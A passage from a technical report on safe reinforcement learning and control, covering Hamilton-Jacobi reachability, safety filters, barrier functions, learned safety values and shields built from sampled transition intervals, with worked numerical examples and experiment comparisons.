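The 95% applies to each state separately, so the bound could still be wrong somewhere in the region. But Fisac and colleagues prove that it is enough for the bound to be correct everywhere on one surface of constant V between the current state and the boundary. Under this report's sign convention, a system at V = −10 must pass through −5 before it reaches 0. If the bound is correct in every state where V = −5, the safest action can keep the system from crossing that surface, even if the bound is wrong beyond it.

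Estimating the probability that a whole surface is correct was too slow, since the available methods could handle only about 25 sample points. In the flights, the filter instead intervened if the bound had become too doubtful in the *current* state, which is a weaker, local guarantee.

The first flight began in mid-air with an untrained controller and a fixed bound of 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The quadrotor went into free fall, and the filter applied full thrust in time to stop it just above the floor. Control then switched rapidly back and forth at the boundary. The same would happen with the car if its brakes worked better than the worst case, because V would drop below zero as soon as it braked, and the learner would regain control and drive it back to the boundary. The interruptions slowed learning because the data showed little about the learner's own commands. The quadrotor never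 hit the floor, and the controller managed to climb after about 40 seconds and roughly followed its target path after 60.

In the second flight, the quadrotor computed a new disturbance bound from its first ten seconds of data. The bound was too tight, so the resulting safe region included states that later data showed to be unsafe. The quadrotor then measured disturbances close to the edge of the bound, so the filter kept it away from the ground. With twenty seconds of data, it computed a better bound and a safe region between the first two in size.

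The third experiment added a fan that the model did not account for. Without the check on the current state, the quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground even though the filter worked as designed, but with the check it stayed out of the airflow. The flights were short and involved only two state variables, but the fan test clearly shows that a correct computation can fail when its bound is wrong.

Later work seeks bounds that hold with certainty. *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) derives such a bound for the Gaussian process under additional assumptions, but the resulting controller is more cautious.

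### Why the grid limits the number of variables

A computer usually stores V at the points of a grid. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, describe a simple method, which looks like this in the sign used here:

V₀(s) = h(s)

V_(k+1)(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of max over w of V_k(s + Δt · f(s, a, w)) }

This is the shield's backward computation with numbers in place of the labels "lost" and "not lost". The next state usually falls between grid points, so the computer interpolates. Apart from the interpolation error, the result approaches the true safety value as the time step Δt shrinks. The computation has to start from h because a constant higher than every value of h also satisfies the second line and could wrongly mark every state as dangerous.

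Each extra state variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 101 points per variable, the braking car needs about 10,000 points, a system with three variables needs a million, and one with six needs a trillion. At four bytes per point, the six-variable grid takes up more than 4 terabytes. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six variables.

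Computations that used to take minutes or hours now take milliseconds, but only for small systems. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, timed a new solver on a workstation graphics card. The test problems were pursuit games, in which one vehicle tries to catch another:

| State variables | Points per variable | Total points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
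| 3 | 51 | 0.13 million | 8.9 ms |
| 3 | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 0.92 million | 16 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms |

With three variables, doubling the grid resolution multiplied the number of points by about 8 and the computing time by about 11, since a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. At these speeds, a robot could recompute its safe region whenever the wind or the road surface changes. But Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants", meaning that the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

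In their tests, the computed boundary also depended on numerical details. With four variables and default settings, their solver's dangerous region was about 7% smaller than that of the standard software. The two programs smoothed the solution and treated the edges of the grid differently. When these choices were matched, the gap shrank to 0.6% or less. Underestimating the dangerous region is more harmful than overestimating it, so a filter should keep some distance from the computed boundary.

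Engineers can split some larger systems into subsystems, solve each separately, and combine the answers. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes exact results obtained this way for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. If the subsystems influence one another too strongly, engineers can treat the variables of one as a disturbance to another, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe region smaller. Neural networks can approximate V for still larger systems, but with a weaker guarantee.

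### Forward sets, barrier functions and discretised shields

Three other methods also protect a system with known dynamics:

| Method | What engineers must supply | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value on a grid | Dynamics and a disturbance bound | The largest safe region, up to numerical error | Grows exponentially with the state variables |
| Forward reachable set | The same, plus a plan to check | That this plan avoids catastrophe | A new computation for every plan |
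| Control barrier function | Dynamics that are linear in the action, and a valid function | That the system stays in the function's region | Finding the function |
| Discretised shield | Dynamics and a disturbance bound, plus a division into cells | Safety from every cell that the shield accepts | Grows exponentially with the state variables |

A forward reachable set contains every state that the system can reach from its current state by following a given plan, under any possible disturbance. If the set contains no catastrophic state, the plan is safe. This check also works with a larger set that encloses the true one, so engineers can choose a shape that is easy to compute.

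A zonotope is such a shape. It consists of a centre c and a list of line segments g₁ to g_m, and contains all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_m g_m, with every β between −1 and 1.

For linear motion, the computer moves the centre and each segment forward, then adds new segments for the latest disturbance. This method needs no grid, so the work grows far more slowly with the number of variables than it does in grid-based methods. Nonlinear motion requires extra segments to cover the error of a linear approximation.

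A car at 20 m/s follows the plan "brake fully", with a braking error of up to 1 m/s² that stays constant within each second. After one second the reachable set is centred at 17.5 metres and 15 m/s, with one segment of (0.5, 1), so the car has travelled between 17 and 18 metres. After two seconds it has travelled between 28 and 32 metres. After five seconds it has travelled at most 50 metres, the same distance as the safety value gave. The plan therefore passes if the wall is 55 metres away and fails if it is 45 metres away. A state that fails this check may still be safe, because another plan, such as steering around the wall, might pass.

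A filter can use such checks to let the learner act only if the next state has a backup plan that has passed, and otherwise execute the previous backup. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) samples many candidate plans to find backups, and proves that if the first action passes, the system stays safe at every later step. When the backup is to brake, the plan must last longer than the stopping time, which is four seconds for the car with exact brakes. If the sampling misses a good backup, the filter overrides the learner unnecessarily, but the system stays safe.

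**Control barrier functions.** A control barrier function B is zero or above in a region that the system must not leave. Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, assume dynamics of the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a. In every state of the region, some available action must satisfy

dB/dt ≥ −α·B(s),

where α is a positive constant. The closer B comes to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never crosses zero. The condition is linear in the action, so a computer can find the permitted action closest to the learner's choice with a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that it can solve very quickly.

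For the car with exact brakes, B = −V = d − v²/(2b) is a valid choice. The condition then requires braking of at least b(1 − αB/v). At 20 m/s and α = 1 per second, this gives:

| Gap | Minimum braking with the barrier function | Minimum braking with the boundary filter |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 45 m | 3.75 m/s² | 0 |
| 40 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

The barrier function avoids the sudden switch to full braking, but it restricts the learner earlier. A larger α delays the intervention. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) offers a similar adjustment for linear systems, but engineers must already know a region where the system can remain.

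The hard part is finding a valid B. A three-second gap, B = d − 3v, is invalid above 15 m/s. At 20 m/s and 60 metres, for example, B is zero, so the condition forbids any further decrease. But even under full braking, the gap shrinks by 20 metres per second and the required gap by only 15, so B falls whatever the car does, even though the car could easily stop in 60 metres. The quadratic program then has no solution just when the car needs to brake.

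**Discretised shields.** Shield algorithms for finite games also work on continuous motion once engineers divide the state space into cells. In the resulting game, an action can lead to any cell reachable by that action from some point in the current cell, and the opponent picks the worst of these. The guarantee still holds, but rounding errors add up from step to step.

Suppose the car's cells are 5 metres long and 5 m/s wide, and each step lasts one second. Braking from 20 m/s to a stop covers 17.5, 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 metres in successive steps. The game rounds each distance up to a whole cell, which gives 20, 15, 10 and 5, so the shield requires 50 metres instead of 40. With cells 1 metre long it requires 42 metres, but the grid has five times as many cells.

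A discretised shield therefore scales poorly with the number of variables, as the Hamilton-Jacobi grid does, and it also rounds conservatively. But the result is a finite game, which engineers can combine directly with the automaton for any safety property in temporal logic. Hamilton-Jacobi methods need a separate construction for rules that depend on past events or specific times. Hirsch and colleagues show how to build the value function for some timed rules by solving one task after another.

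## Learning the safe region through a reachability constraint

Computing the safety value on a grid requires equations of motion and becomes impractical beyond about six state variables. An agent can instead learn the value from experience, much as Q-learning estimates returns. It needs no model of the dynamics, but it must observe the violation function h in every state it visits. A neural network can replace the grid. However, the estimate is wrong at first, and the agent corrects it partly by violating the constraint.

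### The discounted safety update

Without discounting, the safety value satisfies V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}, where s′ is the state that follows action a. The worst violation from now on is either the current one or the worst one after the best available action. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this equation to reinforcement learning by adding a discount factor γ:

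V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}.

The effect is as if every step had a probability of 1 − γ of ending the run, leaving h(s) as the result.

Discounting makes the update a contraction, so it brings any two estimates closer together. Suppose two estimates differ by at most 8 in any state. Taking the minimum over actions and the maximum with h cannot widen this gap, and multiplying by γ = 0.9 cuts it to 7.2. After 50 updates it is about 0.04, so every starting estimate leads to the same answer. Without discounting, the gap can stay at 8 forever. The undiscounted grid computation therefore has to start from h, whereas a neural network starts from arbitrary values. Akametalu and colleagues point out that discounting also allows the old solution to be used as the starting point when the model of the system changes slightly.

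A short chain of states shows the update at work. A robot slides over ice towards a drop at one cell per step, and no action changes its motion. Let h be minus the number of free cells ahead, and 1 after the fall. Every state on the chain is doomed, so every true safety value is 1. With γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at 0, the updates give:

| Free cells ahead | h | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Update 5 | Update 6 |
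|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | −0.40 | −0.67 | −0.83 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.56 | −0.56 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.29 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| fallen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The warning moves back one cell per update and weakens as it goes. The values stop changing after the sixth update, and the state with four free cells stays at −0.31. The estimate therefore classifies that state as safe, although the robot will fall five steps later.

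Discounting always errs in this direction because the update mixes in the current violation h(s), which is never higher than the true safety value. The estimated safe region therefore contains the true one and some dangerous states. Raising γ towards 1 removes the error. In this example, the estimate detects the drop from at most 3 cells away at γ = 0.9, from 12 cells at 0.99 and from 43 at 0.999. But a high γ slows learning. After 100 updates, less than 0.003% of the initial error can remain at γ = 0.9, but up to 90% can remain at γ = 0.999. Training can therefore start with a low γ, which quickly gives a short-sighted estimate, and raise it gradually.

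Designers can also compensate for the discounting by lowering the threshold below zero. Akametalu and colleagues prove that this works for a slightly different discounted update. If |h| never exceeds L and the worst moment comes within k steps, accepting only states with a value below −L(1 − γᵏ) is enough. With L = 5, γ = 0.99 and k = 10, the threshold is about −0.48.

*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) avoids the distortion by adding up costs instead of taking a maximum. The cost is zero everywhere except in the states of interest, so the discounted total differs from zero exactly when the run enters one of them, whatever the value of γ. Standard reinforcement learning can handle this total directly. The result is exact in theory, but a neural network's approximation error can hide it. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 incurred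 100 steps later adds less than 0.00003 to the total, which a network with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish from zero.

### Worst violation and total cost

A limit on total cost and a reachability constraint can rank two flights in opposite order. Suppose a drone must keep its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. On one flight, it flies 5 centimetres too low for 60 steps. On the other, it drops to the floor, and the crash ends the run after four steps outside that range.

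| Flight | Cost at 1 per violating step | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly low for 60 steps | 60 | 0.05 m |
| Crash | 4 | 0.5 m |

A cost limit of 25 allows the crash but rules out the harmless flight. The reachability constraint rules out both, since both values are above zero, but it rates the crash ten times worse. This difference matters when the agent is already in a dangerous state and can only choose between violations.

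### Maximising reward inside the safe region

An agent that always minimises the safety value is as cautious as possible and never completes its task. In Yu and colleagues' reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, the objective depends on the starting state. If the agent can stay safe from that state, it maximises return while keeping its own policy's safety value at or below zero. If it cannot, it ignores return and minimises the worst violation.

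The constraint uses the safety value of the current policy, so the update uses the action the policy would take instead of the minimum over actions. As with a safety filter, the agent needs the safest action only at the edge of the safe region. Yu and colleagues prove that if training starts from every state in the safe region, any policy that satisfies the constraint is safe throughout that region. If training starts from only a few states, this guarantee does not cover the rest of the region.

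The agent doesn't know in advance where the safe region is. Yu and colleagues solve this with a multiplier λ(s), a weight that a separate network learns for each state. The policy maximises

return − λ(s) × safety value.

Suppose one manoeuvre has a return of 10 and a safety value of 0.5, and another has a return of 8 and a safety value of −0.5. When the multiplier λ is 1, their scores are 9.5 and 8.5, so the policy picks the unsafe one. The multiplier grows as long as the safety value is positive, and at λ = 3 the scores are 8.5 and 9.5, so the policy switches to the safe one. In a dangerous state, no manoeuvre brings the safety value down to zero, so the multiplier climbs to its upper limit, which distinguishes the state from safer ones and makes safety outweigh reward.

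The convergence proof requires the value estimates to update fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. It also assumes deterministic dynamics and finitely many states and actions. None of the neural-network experiments meets all of these conditions. Even under these conditions, the proof guarantees only a locally optimal policy.

In the simplest experiment, a point mass had to stay inside a box, and the learned safe region closely matched a numerical solution. In the next, a simulated quadrotor had to track a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitude band. Over five runs, the trained policies stayed inside the band and tracked the circle closely wherever the band allowed it. A method based on a hand-designed barrier function was also safe, but its quadrotor only moved horizontally. Methods that used penalties or average-cost limits earned higher returns but frequently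 violated the constraint.

### Allowing for chance

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the worst violation is a poor training signal. A drone that is 5 centimetres too low for 60 steps has the same safety value as one that is 5 centimetres too low once, so the agent gains nothing by shortening the violation and may stay outside the safe region when it could return. In a stochastic environment, the strict safe region also contains few states, as it does with a classical shield.

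Their algorithm, RESPO, learns the probability p(s) that the agent will break the rule even if it follows the safest policy. The update resembles the one for the safety value:

p(s) = 1 if s breaks the rule, and γp(s′) otherwise.

Averaging over many observed next states s′ turns this into a probability, slightly reduced by the discount. The policy then maximises

(1 − p) × (return − λ × cost) − p × cost,

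where the cost is the discounted sum of violations. At p = 0 the agent pursues reward under a constraint of zero cost, and at p = 1 it only reduces violations. The robot on the oily platform, with five free cells at speed 3, has a p of about 0.12, so its objective is mostly about reward. This is a weighting and sets no limit on the probability of catastrophe, which a shield with a risk budget does.

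For deterministic environments, Ganai and colleagues prove that the best policy returns to the safe region whenever it can, provided that γ is close enough to 1. They tested RESPO on simulated robots against seven other safe methods, including Yu and colleagues' reachability-constrained learning. RESPO generally earned the most reward among the safe methods, with few or no violations. When another method earned more, it also had several times as many violations. On a task with buttons and moving obstacles, reachability-constrained learning earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. When Ganai and colleagues replaced the summed cost in RESPO with the worst violation, violations rose sharply, which supports their objection.

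### Learning from recorded data

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot cause accidents while learning. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates the safe region from such a dataset with a method called FISOR. The dataset contains both safe and unsafe runs, so the accidents happened when the data was collected.

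The minimum over actions includes actions that are not in the data, and if the network's estimate for one of them is far too low, a dangerous state looks safe. FISOR therefore estimates the minimum from recorded actions only, using an average that gives more weight to low values. Suppose the data contain two actions in a state, with safety values of −1 and 3. Their ordinary average is 1, which would mark the state as dangerous although one action is safe. If values below the estimate get nine times the weight of values above it, the result is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6, which correctly marks the state as safe.

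FISOR learns the safety values first, then the reward values, and then the policy, so errors in one do not feed back into the others as they can in Yu and colleagues' method. The policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to safe actions with high reward in the safe region and to actions that lead to smaller violations elsewhere. On DSRL, a standard benchmark for this setting, FISOR was the only method tested that achieved satisfactory safety in every task, and it had the highest return in most of them.

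### Diffusion policies

FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left and steering right are both safe, but anything in between leads to a crash. A diffusion policy can assign high probability to both safe actions. Most earlier reachability methods use a policy with a single peak, which must favor one side or risk putting some probability in the middle.

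*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trains a diffusion policy online, from data the agent collects as it learns. In states that look safe, training pushes the policy towards actions with higher reward, as long as those actions also look safe. In states that look dangerous, it pushes the policy towards actions that make the worst violation smaller. The algorithm decides which case applies by taking one action from the policy and seven random variations of it, and checking whether any of the eight has a safety value of zero or below.

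The main comparison on a standard benchmark used two simulated bodies with a speed limit, a swimmer and a running "half-cheetah". The cost is the number of steps above the limit in an episode of 1,000. CAL and ALGD limit the average cost to 25, and ALGD also has a diffusion policy. RAC is a version of Yu and colleagues' method. The figures are means over five training runs per method, measured on the finished policies:

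| Method | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| RAC | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| ALGD | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| Safe Score Matching | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

Safe Score Matching had by far the lowest costs and gave up little reward, even though RESPO trained for ten million steps and the others for one million. RAC's result on the half-cheetah shows a weakness of learned multipliers. In two of the five runs, the multiplier fell to almost zero, and the final policy broke the speed limit at nearly every step. RAC's constraint is formally as strict as the one in Safe Score Matching, so a strict formulation alone does not guarantee a safe policy.

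Li and colleagues also tested a quadrotor that followed a circle, a quadrotor that had to reach a target state, and a model of an F-16 aircraft with 16 state variables. Their method had the lowest tracking error on the circle task, the lowest final error on the target task and the highest success rate on the F-16 task. They measured safety by how often a policy broke the rule from a starting state it had classified as safe. Safe Score Matching did best on the target and F-16 tasks. On the circle task, RESPO's classifications were more reliable, even though it classified more states as safe. CAL was the least reliable on all three tasks.

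It is less clear how much of this success comes from reachability. On a driving task, Safe Score Matching earned a reward of 36.1 with a cost of 1.0. A diffusion policy with an ordinary average-cost limit of zero performed almost the same, with a reward of 36.3 and a cost of 1.3, while a conventional policy under the same limit earned 29.0 with a cost of 5.7. Most of the improvement on that task therefore came from using a diffusion policy.

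### Violations before the value is known

A reachability constraint cannot protect an agent that has not yet learned the safety value, whereas a shield computed from a model can protect the agent before it learns anything. Until the robot on the ice has seen a fall, its data don't distinguish the last cell from any other, unless h already rises steeply there.

The experiments confirm this. Yu and colleagues report more violations early in training than with conservative methods, because their agent explores the boundary of the safe region instead of avoiding it. Ganai and colleagues leave limiting violations during training to future work. Safe Score Matching began its speed-limit training with 30,000 random actions, and its costs peaked within the first 100,000 steps. On the swimmer, the mean cost fell from 4.6 after a quarter of training to 0.5 at the end. These figures come from separate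 tests of the policy at each stage, so they don't count the violations the agent committed while exploring.

This makes the methods suitable for training in a simulator. What matters then is whether the finished policy is safe outside it.

### Errors at the boundary

A learned safety value can be accurate on average and still lead to accidents. The highest rewards are often close to the boundary of the safe region, so maximising reward pushes the policy towards states where a small error changes the sign of the estimated value. Taking the minimum over actions makes the problem worse. If three fatal actions all have a true value of 0.5 and the network estimates them at 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, the minimum is −0.1 and the state looks safe.

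*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning preserves correct labels for actions that keep the agent in the safe region, because those actions lead to states the proof already covers. The proof assumes nothing about the states reached by actions that leave the region, so the paper has to assume that the learned values mark those actions as unsafe, which they must do to prevent accidents.

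In one test, Li and colleagues varied how many candidate actions the algorithm checks when it classifies a state. They ran each version of the three-dimensional quadrotor from the same 500 starting states:

| Candidate actions | Episodes with a violation | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 8 (default) | 2.2% | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.6% | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0% | 0.45 |

The default version broke the rule in 11 episodes, but other versions completed all 500 without a violation, so the failures were avoidable. Using 32 candidates would have been the safest choice for this task, but increasing the number of candidates did not reliably reduce violations under other settings for the random variations. Zero failures in 500 independent trials is also still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% at 95% confidence, so a clean result does not prove safety.

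### Margins, statistics and proof

The simplest remedy is to add a margin: if the learned value is never wrong by more than ε, a policy that accepts only states with learned values of −ε or below will never accept a dangerous one. With ε = 0.2, for example, a state with a learned value of −0.1 could have a true value of 0.1, so the policy must treat it as dangerous. Li and colleagues prove this guarantee for their method but set the margin to zero in their experiments. They acknowledge that a reliable ε is hard to obtain for a network that learns from changing data.

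*HJ-Gauss* (2026) computes the safety value by random sampling and derives an error bound E under explicit mathematical conditions. It classifies states with estimates below −E as safe and those above E as unsafe, and leaves those in between undecided. With a chosen probability, all the safe and unsafe classifications are correct. A robot that avoids the undecided states has less room to operate.

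When no error bound is available, engineers can measure the errors instead. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara (2025) uses conformal prediction to address the problem that the learned safe policy may do worse than the learned value predicts. This statistical method uses errors on test runs to set a margin for new ones. With 99 test runs, for instance, the next run's error has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the fifth-largest test error, if that run comes from the same distribution. Tabbara uses the method to decide when a system should switch from its normal controller to the learned safe policy, and derives a probabilistic guarantee for the combination.

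*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) adjusts the threshold itself. It searches for the least restrictive threshold at which an accepted state is truly safe with probability at least 1 − ε, and attaches a confidence level to that bound. A smaller ε requires more tests. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 688 random states without a failure show, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 1% of accepted states are unsafe. Showing that at most one in a million is unsafe takes about 6.9 million such states.

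Statistical guarantees of this type bring back the averaging that reachability constraints were meant to remove. A region can pass the test with 1% of its states unsafe, and if those states lie along a high-reward part of the boundary, the policy may visit them on every run. The test states should therefore come from runs of the finished policy, and engineers have to repeat the test whenever the policy or its environment changes.

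Formal verification checks every state in a region instead of relying on averages. A verifier searches for a counterexample, a state where the learned value violates the conditions for safety, and training continues with each one it finds until none remain. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) points out that a few scattered counterexamples correct the network only at nearby states. It proposes searching the state space more systematically, so that the counterexamples trace the shape of the failure region. Its training also begins by shrinking the candidate safe region, which leaves the verifier less to prove. The proof applies to the equations of motion given to the verifier, so certifying a robot this way requires a model even if the robot learned without one.

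## How much of the transition model must be known in advance

Suppose a robot reaches a steel plate in the floor of a building it has never entered. The plate may be solid and lead to a store of crates worth more than everything else within reach, or it may be a loose cover over a shaft, in which case the robot falls as soon as it rolls on. The two possible buildings are otherwise identical, so the robot sees the same images and earns the same rewards in both until it touches the plate.

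Let p be the probability that the robot ever tries the plate. This probability is the same in both buildings because the robot's experience is identical until it tries the plate. The robot therefore falls with probability p in the building with the shaft and finds the crates with probability p in the other. A learner that guarantees at most a 1% chance of falling has at most a 1% chance of finding the crates, and a learner that guarantees no falls never finds them. A better algorithm or more computing power wouldn't help, because neither adds information about the plate.

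*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a problem of this kind "Heaven or Hell". It points out that nearly all learning theory avoids such problems by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for example by being reset. Without that assumption, the agent needs either prior knowledge or outside help.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents that rule out no computable environment beforehand and eventually act optimally in whichever one they are in. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every event either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent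 ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. It still counts as optimal, because the definition compares it only with the best policy from its current position, which may be one where every policy does equally badly.

### What each kind of knowledge supports

Engineers rarely know everything about an environment or nothing at all. The first four rows of this table run from strong to weak, and anyone who has the knowledge in one row can derive the next:

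| Known in advance | Guarantee it supports |
|---|---|
| Exact transition probabilities | Any achievable limit on the probability of catastrophe, from the first step |
| An interval for the probability of each possible transition | The same kind of limit, calculated for the worst probabilities in the intervals |
| Which transitions are possible | Complete avoidance, wherever some policy can achieve it |
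| A conservative abstraction, which may include impossible transitions | Complete avoidance, but from fewer states and with more blocked actions |
| A minimum probability for every possible transition | None by itself, but with enough data it rules out transitions that nobody has observed |
| Earlier data | Intervals that hold with a stated confidence, useful only for actions the data cover well |
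| A simulator | Intervals for every action, valid in reality only if the simulator is accurate |
| A safe fallback policy | Safety while the agent follows it |

A list of possible transitions is much less useful when some failures are rare, because it doesn't include their probabilities. A shield built from such a list keeps a robot parked on an oily platform whether its brakes fail one time in ten or one time in a million.

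A fallback policy gives the agent more freedom only if the agent can determine from which states the fallback still works. If the fallback is to brake a car, for example, the controller needs the car's stopping distance.

A safety abstraction reduces how much engineers need to know. One of the tests in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a Pac-Man maze with 28 free cells, where the coins alone have about 268 million possible arrangements. The coins don't affect whether the ghost catches Pac-Man, so the shield's model can leave them out and needs only 4,624 states.

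### From trials to intervals

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how to build a shield when the transition probabilities are unknown but a simulator is available. The simulator runs every action in every state many times. The Clopper-Pearson method then turns the count of each outcome into an interval that contains its true probability with a chosen confidence.

Suppose an action causes no failure in N trials. Its true failure probability could still be above zero, and the upper end of the interval is the highest value u that would produce such a clean record with probability τ/2, where 1 − τ is the confidence:

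(1 − u)^N = τ/2, which gives u = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

After 1,000 trials with no failures, u is about 0.37% at two-sided 95% confidence (τ = 0.05). If the agent uses the action 20 times, the probability of at least one failure could be as high as 1 − (1 − 0.0037)^20, or about 7%. The trials therefore can't justify a 1% risk limit for a run in which the agent needs this action 20 times.

A model contains many transitions, which makes the problem worse. One of the paper's test environments is a 15 × 15 grid with five actions. Each action leads to at most five cells, so there are up to 5,625 possible transitions. If every interval had its own confidence of 95%, about 280 of them could miss the true value, and one missed value in the wrong place can break the guarantee. The method therefore divides the permitted 5% error among all the intervals. By the union bound, the probability that any of them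 is wrong is then at most 5%. Each interval has to be wider in return. For an action with 1,000 clean trials, the limits become:

| Intervals that must all be correct | Highest failure probability per use | Over 20 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 7% |
| 5,625 (possible transitions known) | 1.2% | 22% |
| 253,125 (any cell might lead to any other) | 1.6% | 28% |

The required number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of intervals. With 253,125 intervals, about 4,400 clean trials per action bring the limit back to 0.37%.

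The last row also has a more serious problem. If the engineers don't know which transitions are possible, no number of trials can prove that one is impossible, because u never reaches zero. The worst case then includes a small chance of jumping from any cell straight onto a bomb. The paper addresses this by assuming a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If the minimum is 2%, then after 1,000 trials with the same outcome, that outcome has a probability of at least 98.4%, so no other transition can have a probability of 2% or more. But someone has to know the minimum, and a fault that occurs once in ten thousand uses would violate it.

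### The worst case inside the intervals

An MDP with a set of possible probabilities for each action is called a robust MDP. Its lowest achievable risk, β, follows from the same recursion as for exact probabilities, with an added maximum over the set:

```
β(s) = 1    if s is catastrophic
β(s) = min over actions a of  max over P in the set for (s, a) of  Σ P(s′) · β(s′)    otherwise
```

For intervals, the inner maximum is easy to find. The algorithm first gives each outcome its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcomes first, up to their upper limits.

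The robot on the oily platform, with five free cells ahead at speed 3, has a true minimum risk of 11.8% if the brakes fail one time in ten. Suppose the engineers don't know this rate but do know that it is the same everywhere. They test the brakes and observe failures in exactly a tenth of the trials:

| Trials | 95% interval for brake failure | Worst-case risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% to 44.5% | 64% |
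| 1,000 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 14.6% |
| 20,000 | 9.6% to 10.4% | 12.4% |

The robot could meet a limit of 13% for the run, but after 1,000 trials the engineers can't prove this, so the method produces no shield for this starting state. After 20,000 trials, the method produces one.

The shield then uses risk budgets, as in the construction for exact probabilities, except that the average of the declared budgets must stay within the current budget even under the worst probabilities in the set. With a risk limit of 1% and a confidence level of 95%, the sampling has at most a 5% chance of producing a model in which any interval misses the true probability. If all the intervals are right, every policy the shield permits has at most a 1% chance of catastrophe. If any interval is wrong, the guarantee fails for every run that uses that shield, and more runs don't correct the error.

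In the proof that the shield admits every safe policy, "safe" means within the limit for *all* probabilities in the set. The shield therefore blocks a policy that is safe in the real environment but unsafe for some other values in the intervals, until more data narrow the intervals.

### Point estimates compared with intervals

A simpler method is to treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. This is most dangerous when data are scarce. An action that is fatal 5% of the time has a 60% chance of causing no failure in ten trials, in which case its estimated risk is zero. An agent that seeks reward will tend to find such actions, because shortcuts that wrongly appear safe often yield high reward.

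*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares four shields in six environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. One shield uses the exact transition probabilities, one uses point estimates, and two use intervals, one with and one without knowledge of which transitions are possible. The point-estimate shield often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although its agents frequently earned high rewards. Both interval shields met the requirement wherever they could be built. Their agents earned less with few samples but came close to the results with exact probabilities as the number of samples grew.

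In a version of Pac-Man where the controls sometimes slip, the interval method could not produce a shield from the smallest samples, even with a permitted risk of 50%. The version without known transitions needed more samples to establish which transitions exist. For an engineer, a method that returns no shield is more useful than one that returns a shield with an unknown error, but the agent cannot start without a shield.

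The paper averages over three training runs and evaluates each policy on 15 episodes at a time. That is enough to show where point estimates fail, but not to confirm a limit of 1%, which one of the tests uses, so the evidence for limits that low is the mathematical proof. The data requirements also suit a simulator better than a physical machine, since taking 20,000 samples of every action in every cell of the 15 × 15 grid means 22.5 million trials.

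### Shields from recorded data

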